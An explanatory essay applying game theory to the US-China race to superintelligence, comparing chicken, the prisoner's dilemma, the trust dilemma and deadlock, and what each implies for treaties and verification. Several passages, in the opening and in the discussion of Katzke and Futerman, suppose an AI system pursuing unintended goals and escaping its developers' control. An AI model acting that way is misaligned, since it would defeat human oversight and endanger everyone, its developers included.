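# Is the AI race between states a game of chicken or a prisoner's dilemma?

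## What separates a game of chicken from a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race between states is a competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Its furthest goal is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The first country to build it may gain a lead that the other can never close. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists influence over technical standards, access to new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage among the possible rewards. The report is about artificial general intelligence, a somewhat lower bar, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks.

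The race also carries a danger that both rivals share. An AI system may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, a failure that researchers call misalignment. If such a system is capable enough, people may permanently lose control of it, and the resulting catastrophe would spread beyond the country that built it. Precautions take time and money. In the RAND model, a country speeds up by moving resources away from reducing risk, and if a risky system results, both countries are harmed.

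Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It strips the race down to two states with two options each. A state can race, which means developing superintelligence at full speed, or restrain, which means holding back to a pace that keeps catastrophe unlikely. A restrained state may still build a great deal of AI. Two states with two options make four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for what a state gets from each:

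| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R (mutual restraint) | S (restraining alone) |
| State races | T (racing alone) | P (mutual racing) |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff, names taken from the prisoner's dilemma. A payoff measures how much the state itself wants an outcome. Only the order of the payoffs distinguishes the two games, so the tables below rank each state's outcomes from 4 (its favourite) to 1 (its least favourite).

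A state's best response is the choice that gives it the higher payoff against a given choice by its rival. When each state's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Neither state can then gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for both.

### The prisoners and the drivers

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, both get short sentences; if both betray, both get longer ones. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the silent partner gets the longest sentence of all. With racing in the place of betrayal, and the first number in each cell belonging to state A, the table is:

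| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* orders a citizen's preferences about national defence in the same way. The citizen would most like others to pay while he doesn't, then for everyone to pay, then for nobody to pay, and least of all to pay alone. Citizens escape this dilemma because a government can tax them, but rival states have no government above them.

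In the story behind chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, traced the game to two peace activists. The philosopher Bertrand Russell used the teenage dare in 1957 as an analogy for the arms race, and in 1965 Anatol Rapoport turned it into a two-by-two table. *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a study of how states deter one another, labels its four outcomes as the status quo, a win for either side, and conflict:

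| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, A's best response depends on what B does. A does better by racing if B restrains (4 against 3) and by restraining if B races (2 against 1).

### Two comparisons, and sometimes a third

These two tables differ only in how they rank the two worst outcomes. Both prisoners and drivers put T first and R second. Prisoners rank P above S because they would rather both betray than be the only one to stay silent. A driver would rather be the only one to swerve than crash, so S ranks above P. Whether the AI race is chicken or a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on whether a state thinks it is worse for only its rival to race or for both to race.

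T against R settles a separate matter, whether the state would race if the rival held back. Together the two comparisons sort the games:

| | P above S: race if the rival races | S above P: restrain if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| T above R: race if the rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma (or deadlock) | Chicken |
| R above T: restrain if the rival restrains | Trust dilemma | Harmony |

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a player in the prisoner's dilemma has both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. A state has the offensive incentive if T is above R, because it gains by exploiting a rival that holds back. It has the defensive incentive if P is above S, because racing protects it from a rival that races. A player in chicken has only the offensive incentive, and a player in the trust dilemma has only the defensive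 one.

Jervis took his example of the trust dilemma, which many authors call the stag hunt, the assurance game or the coordination game, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. When Jervis applies this to world politics, a state most prefers that all disarm, next that it alone stays armed, then that all arm, and least that it alone is disarmed.

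| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, each state wants to do what the other does, and both like mutual restraint best. According to O'Neill, many game theorists had dismissed the game as trivial for that reason. He credits Jervis with drawing attention to it after years in which chicken and the prisoner's dilemma had overshadowed it. The game isn't trivial, though, because a hunter who doubts his companions has good reason to go after the rabbit, and companions who sense his doubt have good reason to do the same.

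Harmony is the easy case. R beats T and S beats P, so restraint is the best response to anything:

| Harmony | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A state would rank the outcomes this way if it thought racing was so dangerous that neither the benefits of winning nor the fear of a rival winning could justify the added danger.

Deadlock gives the same answers as the prisoner's dilemma to both comparisons, and a third one, P against R, separates them. In the prisoner's dilemma both states regret where they end up. In deadlock they do not, because each prefers an open contest to a truce:

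| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

A government could hold this ranking if it thinks the danger is low and its own chances of winning are high. It would gain nothing from an arms control treaty, no matter how well inspectors could verify compliance.

If each state always prefers that its rival restrain, the comparison between mutual restraint (R) and mutual racing (P) matters only when racing is better whatever the rival does. That preference means that racing alone (T) beats P, and that R beats restraining alone (S). Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties, six meet this condition: the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken, the trust dilemma, and two versions of harmony that differ only in whether T or S comes second. R beats P in all of these except deadlock, so a state that prefers mutual racing to mutual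 restraint can only be in deadlock.

### Arms races and crises

Glenn Snyder's *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971) compared the two games as models of world politics. Zagare (2018), in *The Deterrence Project*, calls the article seminal. In 1977 Snyder and Paul Diesing followed it with *Conflict Among Nations*, which tested theories of crisis behaviour on sixteen cases. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, refers readers to that book for an extended reinterpretation of crisis bargaining in terms of payoffs.

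Later scholars have classified Snyder's article in two ways. The political scientist James Fearon cites it among works that treat an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which lasting cooperation represents an arms control agreement. O'Neill lists it with studies of threats and deterrence. The article can fit both groups because the ranking of P and S depends on the situation. In an ordinary arms race, matching the rival's weapons is expensive but leaves a state safer than being unarmed against an armed rival, so P is better than S and the prisoner's dilemma fits. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the alternative to backing down may be war, and a government may well prefer to back down. If it does, S is better than P and the game is chicken.

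The race to superintelligence resembles an arms race because it is a build-up over years in which falling behind could be ruinous. It also resembles a crisis that could end in war, because its worst outcome is a disaster for both sides. Scholars have disagreed before about which game fits such a case. O'Neill records that Frank Zagare derived a prisoner's dilemma from a set of axioms for mutual deterrence in 1987, and that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour criticised his assumptions a year later and arrived at chicken.

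For Jervis, changes in the payoffs can move a pair of states from one game to another. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, when T or P falls, or when each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. But if mutual defection becomes so bad that both sides rank it last, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken. A greater fear of shared disaster therefore need not make states cooperate. Once P is below S, each side can gain by convincing the other that it will never back down, because the other then does better by backing down itself. Jervis's example was Charles de Gaulle, who got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners could not bear to lose.

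Jervis worried most about S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects. He thought that fear of being exploited in this way was the main driver of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. How bad S is depends on how easily a rival could destroy the state and, at the extreme, on what losing its sovereignty would mean. Jervis expected that loss to hurt less between countries with compatible ideologies or a common culture than between countries whose values differ sharply.

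His clearest example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about S. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had such a wide margin of safety that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates believed that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

Officials made such comparisons long before anyone drew the tables. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance,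 the better choice.

Jervis, who reprinted the passage, noticed that Nicholson had left out the possibility that neither side would build, and thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson put P above S, which rules out chicken and harmony. His remark about money spent for no gain puts R above P, which rules out deadlock. That leaves the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, which differ in whether Britain valued the defensive advantage (T) more than a frontier with no railways (R). If it did not, the right course was to find out whether Russia would also hold back, and Nicholson's memorandum gave no reason to try.

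*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt fits most of the conflicts scholars have used them to explain, and that the field needs better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The criticism is fair when the games are used for prediction, because in a two-by-two table each state chooses once, at the same moment, between two extremes, while real governments adjust their pace year by year as they watch each other. Abraham and colleagues list sequential moves and private information among the omissions from their own table. Such tables can still help find a comparison that an argument has skipped, as Nicholson's railway example shows.

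### Each state has its own ranking

Two rivals need not rank the outcomes alike. Payoffs represent whatever a government cares about, which may go beyond narrow self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals at all may each do worse than if they had not. Payoffs also depend on beliefs that may be wrong, and Jervis stressed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. In the first years of peace, France was willing to give up more for its security, so it kept the larger army and moved faster against German assertiveness.

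Circumstances can also make the security dilemma acute for some states and not for others. Jervis wrote that after the Napoleonic Wars it was acute for Austria and its neighbours but not for Britain. Britain was an island with a stable government and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria could not because it had strong powers on every side.

Abraham and colleagues assume for simplicity that both countries face the same payoffs and perceive the same risks, and they list both assumptions among the limits of their model. One country might gain more from arriving first, for instance, or manage to push more of the danger onto others. Suppose that state A fears a catastrophe from mutual racing more than it fears domination by B, while B fears domination more. A then ranks the outcomes as in chicken and B as in the prisoner's dilemma:

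| Mixed game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

B races whatever A does. Since B is sure to race, A does better to restrain. In the only equilibrium, B races and A, the state more afraid of catastrophe, restrains.

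## What does each game predict that states will do?

If both states rank the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race, so the prediction is as definite as in the mixed game. Deadlock also ends with both racing, and harmony ends with both restraining. The trust dilemma and chicken each have more than one equilibrium, so the payoffs alone don't determine what the states will do.

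### Where the trust dilemma and chicken can end

In the trust dilemma, if both states restrain, each gets 4 and would drop to 3 by racing alone. If both race, each gets 2 and would drop to 1 by restraining alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, though both states prefer mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a region of this kind in its model of a race to superintelligence, where the result depends on diplomacy and on how well each side signals its intentions. The paper stresses that game theory identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict a rival's choice.

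Chicken has two lopsided equilibria. In one, A races and B restrains; in the other, they swap roles. Each state prefers the equilibrium in which it is the one racing, and if the two are alike, nothing in the payoffs says who should give way. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each state races with some probability. To find it, suppose that B races with probability q. If A races, it can expect qP + (1 − q)T. If A restrains, it can expect qS + (1 − q)R. A has no reason to prefer either choice when the two are equal, which happens when q(S − P) = (1 − q)(T − R), or

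q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The numerator is what a state gains by racing against a restrained rival. The other term in the denominator, S − P, is what it gains by restraining itself against a rival that races. If we treat the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 as amounts and not just ranks, q is one half. Both states then race at the same time in a quarter of cases, and each gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

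Governments don't choose national strategy at random, so the mixed equilibrium is better read as describing two governments that are each unsure whether the other will race. In that equilibrium, B's probability of racing must make A indifferent between racing and not racing, so it depends on A's payoffs, and A's probability likewise depends on B's payoffs.

Chicken also describes some problems of collective action. Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward (1982), in *Chickens, Whales, and Lumpy Goods*, pointed out that people can exploit lakes, fisheries and the atmosphere without much harm up to a critical level, beyond which their value collapses. Suppose a fishery is worth 10 to each of two countries, and saving it costs 4, which one country can pay alone or both can split. A country gets 10 if only the other pays, 8 if they share the cost, 6 if it pays alone and 0 if neither pays. These payoffs make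 the game chicken, and under the formula each country has a one in four chance of refusing to pay. Both refuse one time in sixteen and lose the fishery, although each would rather have paid the full cost. If one country could not save the fishery alone, paying alone would be the worst outcome and the game would no longer be chicken.

According to the formula, a worse collision should make collisions rarer. If P falls from 1 to −7 and nothing else changes, q falls from one half to one tenth, and both states race one time in a hundred. But *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) reaches a different result with a model in which each side can claim disputed territory. Over part of the range of costs, a higher cost of conflict makes conflict more likely. A side that fears conflict more will concede more to avoid it, so its opponent has more to gain from a challenge.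 In the terms used here, one side's fear lowers its own P and raises its opponent's T.

Both sides can end up in the collision without either wanting it. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the border between China and India, where both governments began pushing troops into remote mountain territory in 1958 and 1959. Neither wanted a war, but once committed neither could back down, and they fought one in the autumn of 1962. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in a negotiation by letter over the price of a house. The buyer and seller each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the sale falls through.

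### How a state responds to news about its rival

Mutual racing does not reveal which game two states are in. It is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the trust dilemma, and in chicken two states can blunder into it. Nor does one-sided restraint prove that the game is chicken. In one region of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leading state pauses while the lagging one races, because their positions give them different incentives. The games come apart when a state learns what its rival is going to do:

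| Game | Equilibria | News that the rival will race | News that the rival will restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both race | Race | Race |
| Trust dilemma | Both race, or both restrain | Race | Restrain |
| Chicken | One races and the other restrains, or each races with probability q | Restrain | Race |

If American officials learned that China was about to race at full speed, they would race in a trust dilemma and hold back in chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would already be racing.

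Economists call an action a strategic complement if a player is more inclined to take it when the other player does, and a strategic substitute if the player is less inclined to. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) gives a test to tell them apart. In the notation used here, it compares P − S, the gain from racing against a rival that races, with T − R, the gain from racing against one that restrains. Racing is a complement if P − S is larger and a substitute if T − R is larger. It is therefore always a complement in the trust dilemma, where P − S is positive and T − R is negative, and always a substitute in chicken, where the signs are reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma both gains are positive, so news about the rival can make racing more or less attractive but never changes a state's choice.

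In their later paper, Baliga and Sjöström argue that fear triggers aggression when actions are strategic complements, and that a lack of fear triggers it when they are strategic substitutes. Schelling illustrates the fearful kind with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

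This difference changes the effect of public alarm. In the 2012 paper, Baliga and Sjöström added a third party who knows one leader's true preferences and can only make public statements. If the leaders' choices are complements, a provocateur can make both more aggressive, leaving even the most hawkish leaders worse off than without him. If the choices are substitutes, provocation has no effect, but a pacifist can make his own side back down and the opponent bolder. By the same logic, if a movement in one country won a pause in AI development, a rival in a trust dilemma could be reassured and pause too. In chicken, the pause would encourage the rival to press ahead.

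Jaeger and Paserman looked for these responses in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Their two studies, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The two sides of one conflict may therefore respond differently, as two states that rank the outcomes differently would. Determining whether Washington and Beijing speed up or slow down in response to each other requires evidence on those governments.

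In chicken, the state that first commits visibly and irreversibly to racing gains the advantage, because it convinces its rival that it will never back down. In a trust dilemma, both states gain if one visibly commits to restraint, because the other will then want to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to race doesn't change the rival's choice, and an unconditional promise of restraint only lets the rival exploit the state that made it.

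### What a treaty would need

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state will break a treaty of mutual restraint unless something outside the game penalizes doing so. The penalty on whichever state breaks the treaty first would have to exceed T − R, the gain from racing while the other complies. If it does, and the other state may then race without penalty, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to comply as long as the other does. The treaty could still fail if either state doubted that the other would comply.

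Doubt is the whole problem in a game that starts as a trust dilemma. A state there should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above

(R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. If being the only one to restrain would be much worse, say −7 instead of 1, the threshold falls to one tenth, and a state will race unless it is at least 90% sure that its rival will restrain itself. Wagman (2026) states the same condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In the formula, how much confidence is enough depends on how badly a state would fare if it were wrong. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust between the two governments.

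Inspection can give states that confidence. Abraham and colleagues recommend verification because, in all the games they analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they say that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI. The two claims are compatible in a trust dilemma, where a state that can see its rival complying has no reason to cheat.

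In chicken, the same inspection could backfire. A state wants to race when it knows that its rival is holding back, so a state that learns from an inspector that its rival is complying also learns that cheating would be safe. Verification still exposes cheating, but it protects the treaty only if the cheater then faces consequences.

The obvious way to deter a rival from racing is to threaten to race in return. This threat is credible in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state whose rival is racing prefers to race too. In chicken, the victim would rather restrain itself alone than have both states race (S above P), so it will not carry out the threat, and a rival that knows this can ignore it. Bertrand Russell, a leader of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, publicly expressed this kind of preference when he said that Communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those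 were the only alternatives. In a story Schelling told about the stand-off over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev exploited the same weakness. He remarked to a visiting American that the United States had too little at stake in the city to fight over it. When the visitor asked whether the Soviet Union had enough at stake, Khrushchev admitted that it did not, but pointed out that it was the American side that would have to cross a frontier. Similarly, a state that breaks an AI treaty in chicken leaves its victim to decide whether both will race.

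A penalty other than racing avoids this problem, provided that the victim would rather impose it than let the breach pass. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to win a mutual deal with China on the pace of AI. The same tool could also punish a breach. In chicken, a state already prefers to restrain when its rival races. A penalty greater than T − R would make it also prefer to restrain when its rival restrains, which would turn chicken into harmony. With a penalty that a frightened victim would use, a treaty therefore needs less reassurance in chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma.

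Physical limits on computing could reduce the need for threats. Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* discusses mechanisms built into AI chips. These might stop a chip from running without a current licence, for example, or from joining a large cluster. More sophisticated versions might detect how people use the chips and block uses that an agreement forbids. Detection would be enough in a trust dilemma, but blocking is more useful in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, where a state still wants to cheat even if it knows its rival is complying.

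### Repeated play and a technology built only once

The prospect of future rounds can also keep rivals from cheating, even with no government above them. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with probability w of another round after each one. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both restrain until one cheats, then both race for good. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, instead of R in every round, so neither gains by cheating if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, w must be at least 1/2.

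This reasoning holds only if the victim would carry out the punishment. Abraham and colleagues apply a grim trigger to the AI race, and they note that they assume a country prefers accelerating to holding back if its rival accelerates indefinitely. That assumption puts P above S, so their result does not apply to chicken.

In repeated chicken, a different punishment could work. After a breach, the cheat restrains while the victim races, until the victim has been compensated. Neither would want to deviate, because one state racing while the other restrains is an equilibrium. But the cheat, which has just won by refusing to give way, would have to accept the losing role. Oye thinks repetition may hurt cooperation in chicken, since a driver who refuses to swerve today earns a reputation that may make others swerve tomorrow. He allows that tit-for-tat, which answers each move in kind, can offset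 this effect if the other side believes it will be carried out. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) reaches a similar conclusion. A player facing a credible policy of reciprocity gets its second-best outcome by cooperating and its worst by continuing to cheat, so it should cooperate if it cares enough about the future. Both arguments assume that the threat to reciprocate is credible, which is hard to achieve in chicken.

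Answering in kind also requires conditions that governments often lack. Oye lists agreement on what counts as cheating, the ability to detect it, and enough control at home to change course. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what violated their détente agreement of the 1970s, and arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own. An AI treaty would have to specify what pace of development breaks the agreement, and governments would have to be able to slow down companies they had allowed to race.

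The larger objection is that superintelligence may be built only once. If the winner gains a permanent lead, nobody can punish it afterwards. Oye argues that annual decisions about military budgets resemble a repeated game because each leaves the next much as it was, whereas a surprise attack resembles a game played once because it changes the options and payoffs of every later round. The AI race could include both kinds of game, with years of visible decisions about pace followed by a final sprint that ends the contest.

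If both states knew which round would be the last, they would cheat from the start. Nobody could punish cheating in the last round, so both would cheat then. That would leave no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first. Governments do not know when superintelligence will arrive, though, and the calculation still holds if w is the chance that it does not arrive before the victim can detect a breach and respond. Abraham and colleagues model such a race, in which countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them succeeds. They find that cooperation can last if success in any one round is unlikely and restraint brings higher payoffs in the meantime.

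The objection therefore gets stronger as the finish approaches. With the payoffs above, the grim trigger fails once the states think superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive before anyone could respond to a breach. Faster detection would help by giving a cheat less time to win, but a secret programme near the finish would be very hard to deter. States could therefore cooperate for years and then race at the end.

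A long future can also make agreement harder, because the longer states expect to live with a deal, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Fearon raised this objection in 1998, according to notes on Oye's article at adambrown.info. Salib expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. If he is right, the two governments might each want a pause and still fail to agree on who would be ahead when it began.

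If the states play only once, neither can punish the other later for cheating. This harms cooperation most in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint then needs outside enforcement. In chicken, the states also lose the threat of later punishment, but they no longer have an incentive to build a reputation for never giving way. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium if each state is confident enough that the other is showing restraint now.

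## Why is the AI race usually called a prisoner's dilemma, and who disagrees?

Writers who apply game theory to the AI race usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues put it in their title. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single round of the game between the United States and China. In Root's model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

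The prisoner's dilemma fits a story that spread through Washington after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in policy circles: artificial general intelligence was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. A researcher writing as Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis dates the rise of the case for racing to world dominance to 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. If the first to finish really does dominate for good, a state has an obvious reason to race whether or not its rival does.

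People on every side of the debate also warn that everyone loses if both countries race. This implies only that R is greater than P, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the trust dilemma. To tell the three games apart, an argument must also establish whether T is greater than R and whether P is greater than S.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To illustrate what such a lead would mean, he points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, lost 292 people and killed between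 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead in superintelligence would even let a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. If progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months might give a state this ability.

A safety treaty "seems fanciful" to Aschenbrenner, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that being months behind could mean being behind for ever. He thinks such a treaty would be as unstable as complete nuclear disarmament, because "breakout", a secret dash to superintelligence, would be too easy. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first state to build a few could overpower everyone else. The deep cuts the superpowers agreed to in the 1980s were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a state that secretly built more would still have faced devastating retaliation.

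He argues that states would break out of a truce because they have an incentive to get ahead and because they fear that others will act on the same incentive. The incentive makes cheating better than keeping the truce (T above R), and the fear makes racing a rival better than holding back alone (P above S). Together they make a prisoner's dilemma. Without the incentive it would be a trust dilemma, and the incentive is the weaker half of his case. If breakout is easy, a cheat could pull far ahead of its rival. But as Mateusz points out, ending the race ahead of China is not the same as being better off than under some other strategy. A government that could break out might still prefer a truce if it thought its own superintelligence was likely to escape control.

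Aschenbrenner himself expects extreme safety risks around the arrival of superintelligence. He wants the United States to have a healthy lead, perhaps two years, and to use part of it to make its systems safe if necessary. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting American safety rules. His ranking of T above R thus depends on a lone racer having time to be careful and on its government using that time.

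Opponents of a moratorium often make a shorter argument, that it would give China an advantage. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), another Washington think tank, objected that an American ban would sacrifice tangible benefits and give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks.

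These objections mix two concerns. China gains an advantage only if it keeps going, so that concern affects the comparison between P and S, not the value of a pause that both countries observe. Someone in a trust dilemma would object to stopping alone for the same reason. But a country that pauses loses innovation whether or not its rival also stops, so this loss could put T above R if it outweighs the danger of racing.

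*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at the Belgian university KU Leuven that builds on Roussel and colleagues' model, quotes Pethokoukis and replies to him. It challenges the hidden assumption that losing control of superintelligence would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. A hypersonic missile mainly harms the enemy, while an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its own developer as much as anyone. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide because its scientists understood how the bomb worked and could test it, and the main danger was to the target. If losing control would be harmful enough, a state does better to stop even when its rival has already stopped, so the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The essay concedes that present levels of investment suggest the great powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

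Supporters of racing often add that China will race whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner wants American planners to assume that China will make an all-out effort once Beijing understands the stakes. If that prediction is right, T and R no longer matter, since China holds back in both. The United States is then choosing between P, where both race, and S, where only China does. A state that prefers S to P should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

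The prediction that a state will race whatever its rival does needs support, because a government may race only out of fear that its rival will. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the pro-racing view describes a prisoner's dilemma but rejects the view, partly on the ground that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In a true prisoner's dilemma the rival would already be racing, so this objection works only if the rival ranks the outcomes differently.

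Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, warns against inferring the game from the players' behaviour. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* she compares people who race to build AI with people who play chess. Playing chess doesn't give people the incentives of a chess tournament, and if the prize is for something else, they are playing badly. This matters to her because people use the supposed race to excuse moving fast despite great harm to others, and to give up on coordinating with rivals they presume won't change course. Both excuses work only if moving fast really is the best selfish choice. Her point removes racing behaviour as evidence for the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show which game is the right one.

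Some opponents of restraint may not be in a prisoner's dilemma either. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start their argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. An opponent who rejects arms control because China would cheat has the prisoner's ranking, but one who would reject even a treaty that China was certain to keep prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint (P above R), which is deadlock.

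### The case for the trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the most developed reply to Aschenbrenner in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept his premises that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know about this advantage and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that a state racing under these conditions has to get past three dangers, one after another.

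The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might judge a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid an attack and reject them all. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, but energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Theft wouldn't help the United States either, because rivals who can steal the technology will keep pace, and those who can't will have more reason to attack.

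Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if AI can give a state a decisive advantage. A system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. A lead can also be decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, which leaves researchers little time to work out how to control the system.

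Even a state that kept control of its superintelligence would face a danger at home, and an American government that raced to protect liberal democracy might destroy that democracy instead. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A secret crash programme would also give the public no say in how they used it.

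All three dangers fall on a state that races alone, so they lower T. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would each prefer a truce to racing alone, which puts R above T. They keep P above S because the worst outcome for a state that cares about survival is to be at a rival's mercy. These rankings make the race a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman's paper, along with one by Young, with moving the debate away from the prisoner's dilemma.

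Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table gives this order only if the second number in each cell is the payoff of the state choosing the row. If the first number is, as is usual, restraint is best whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above 8/9. In such a case, they say, verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

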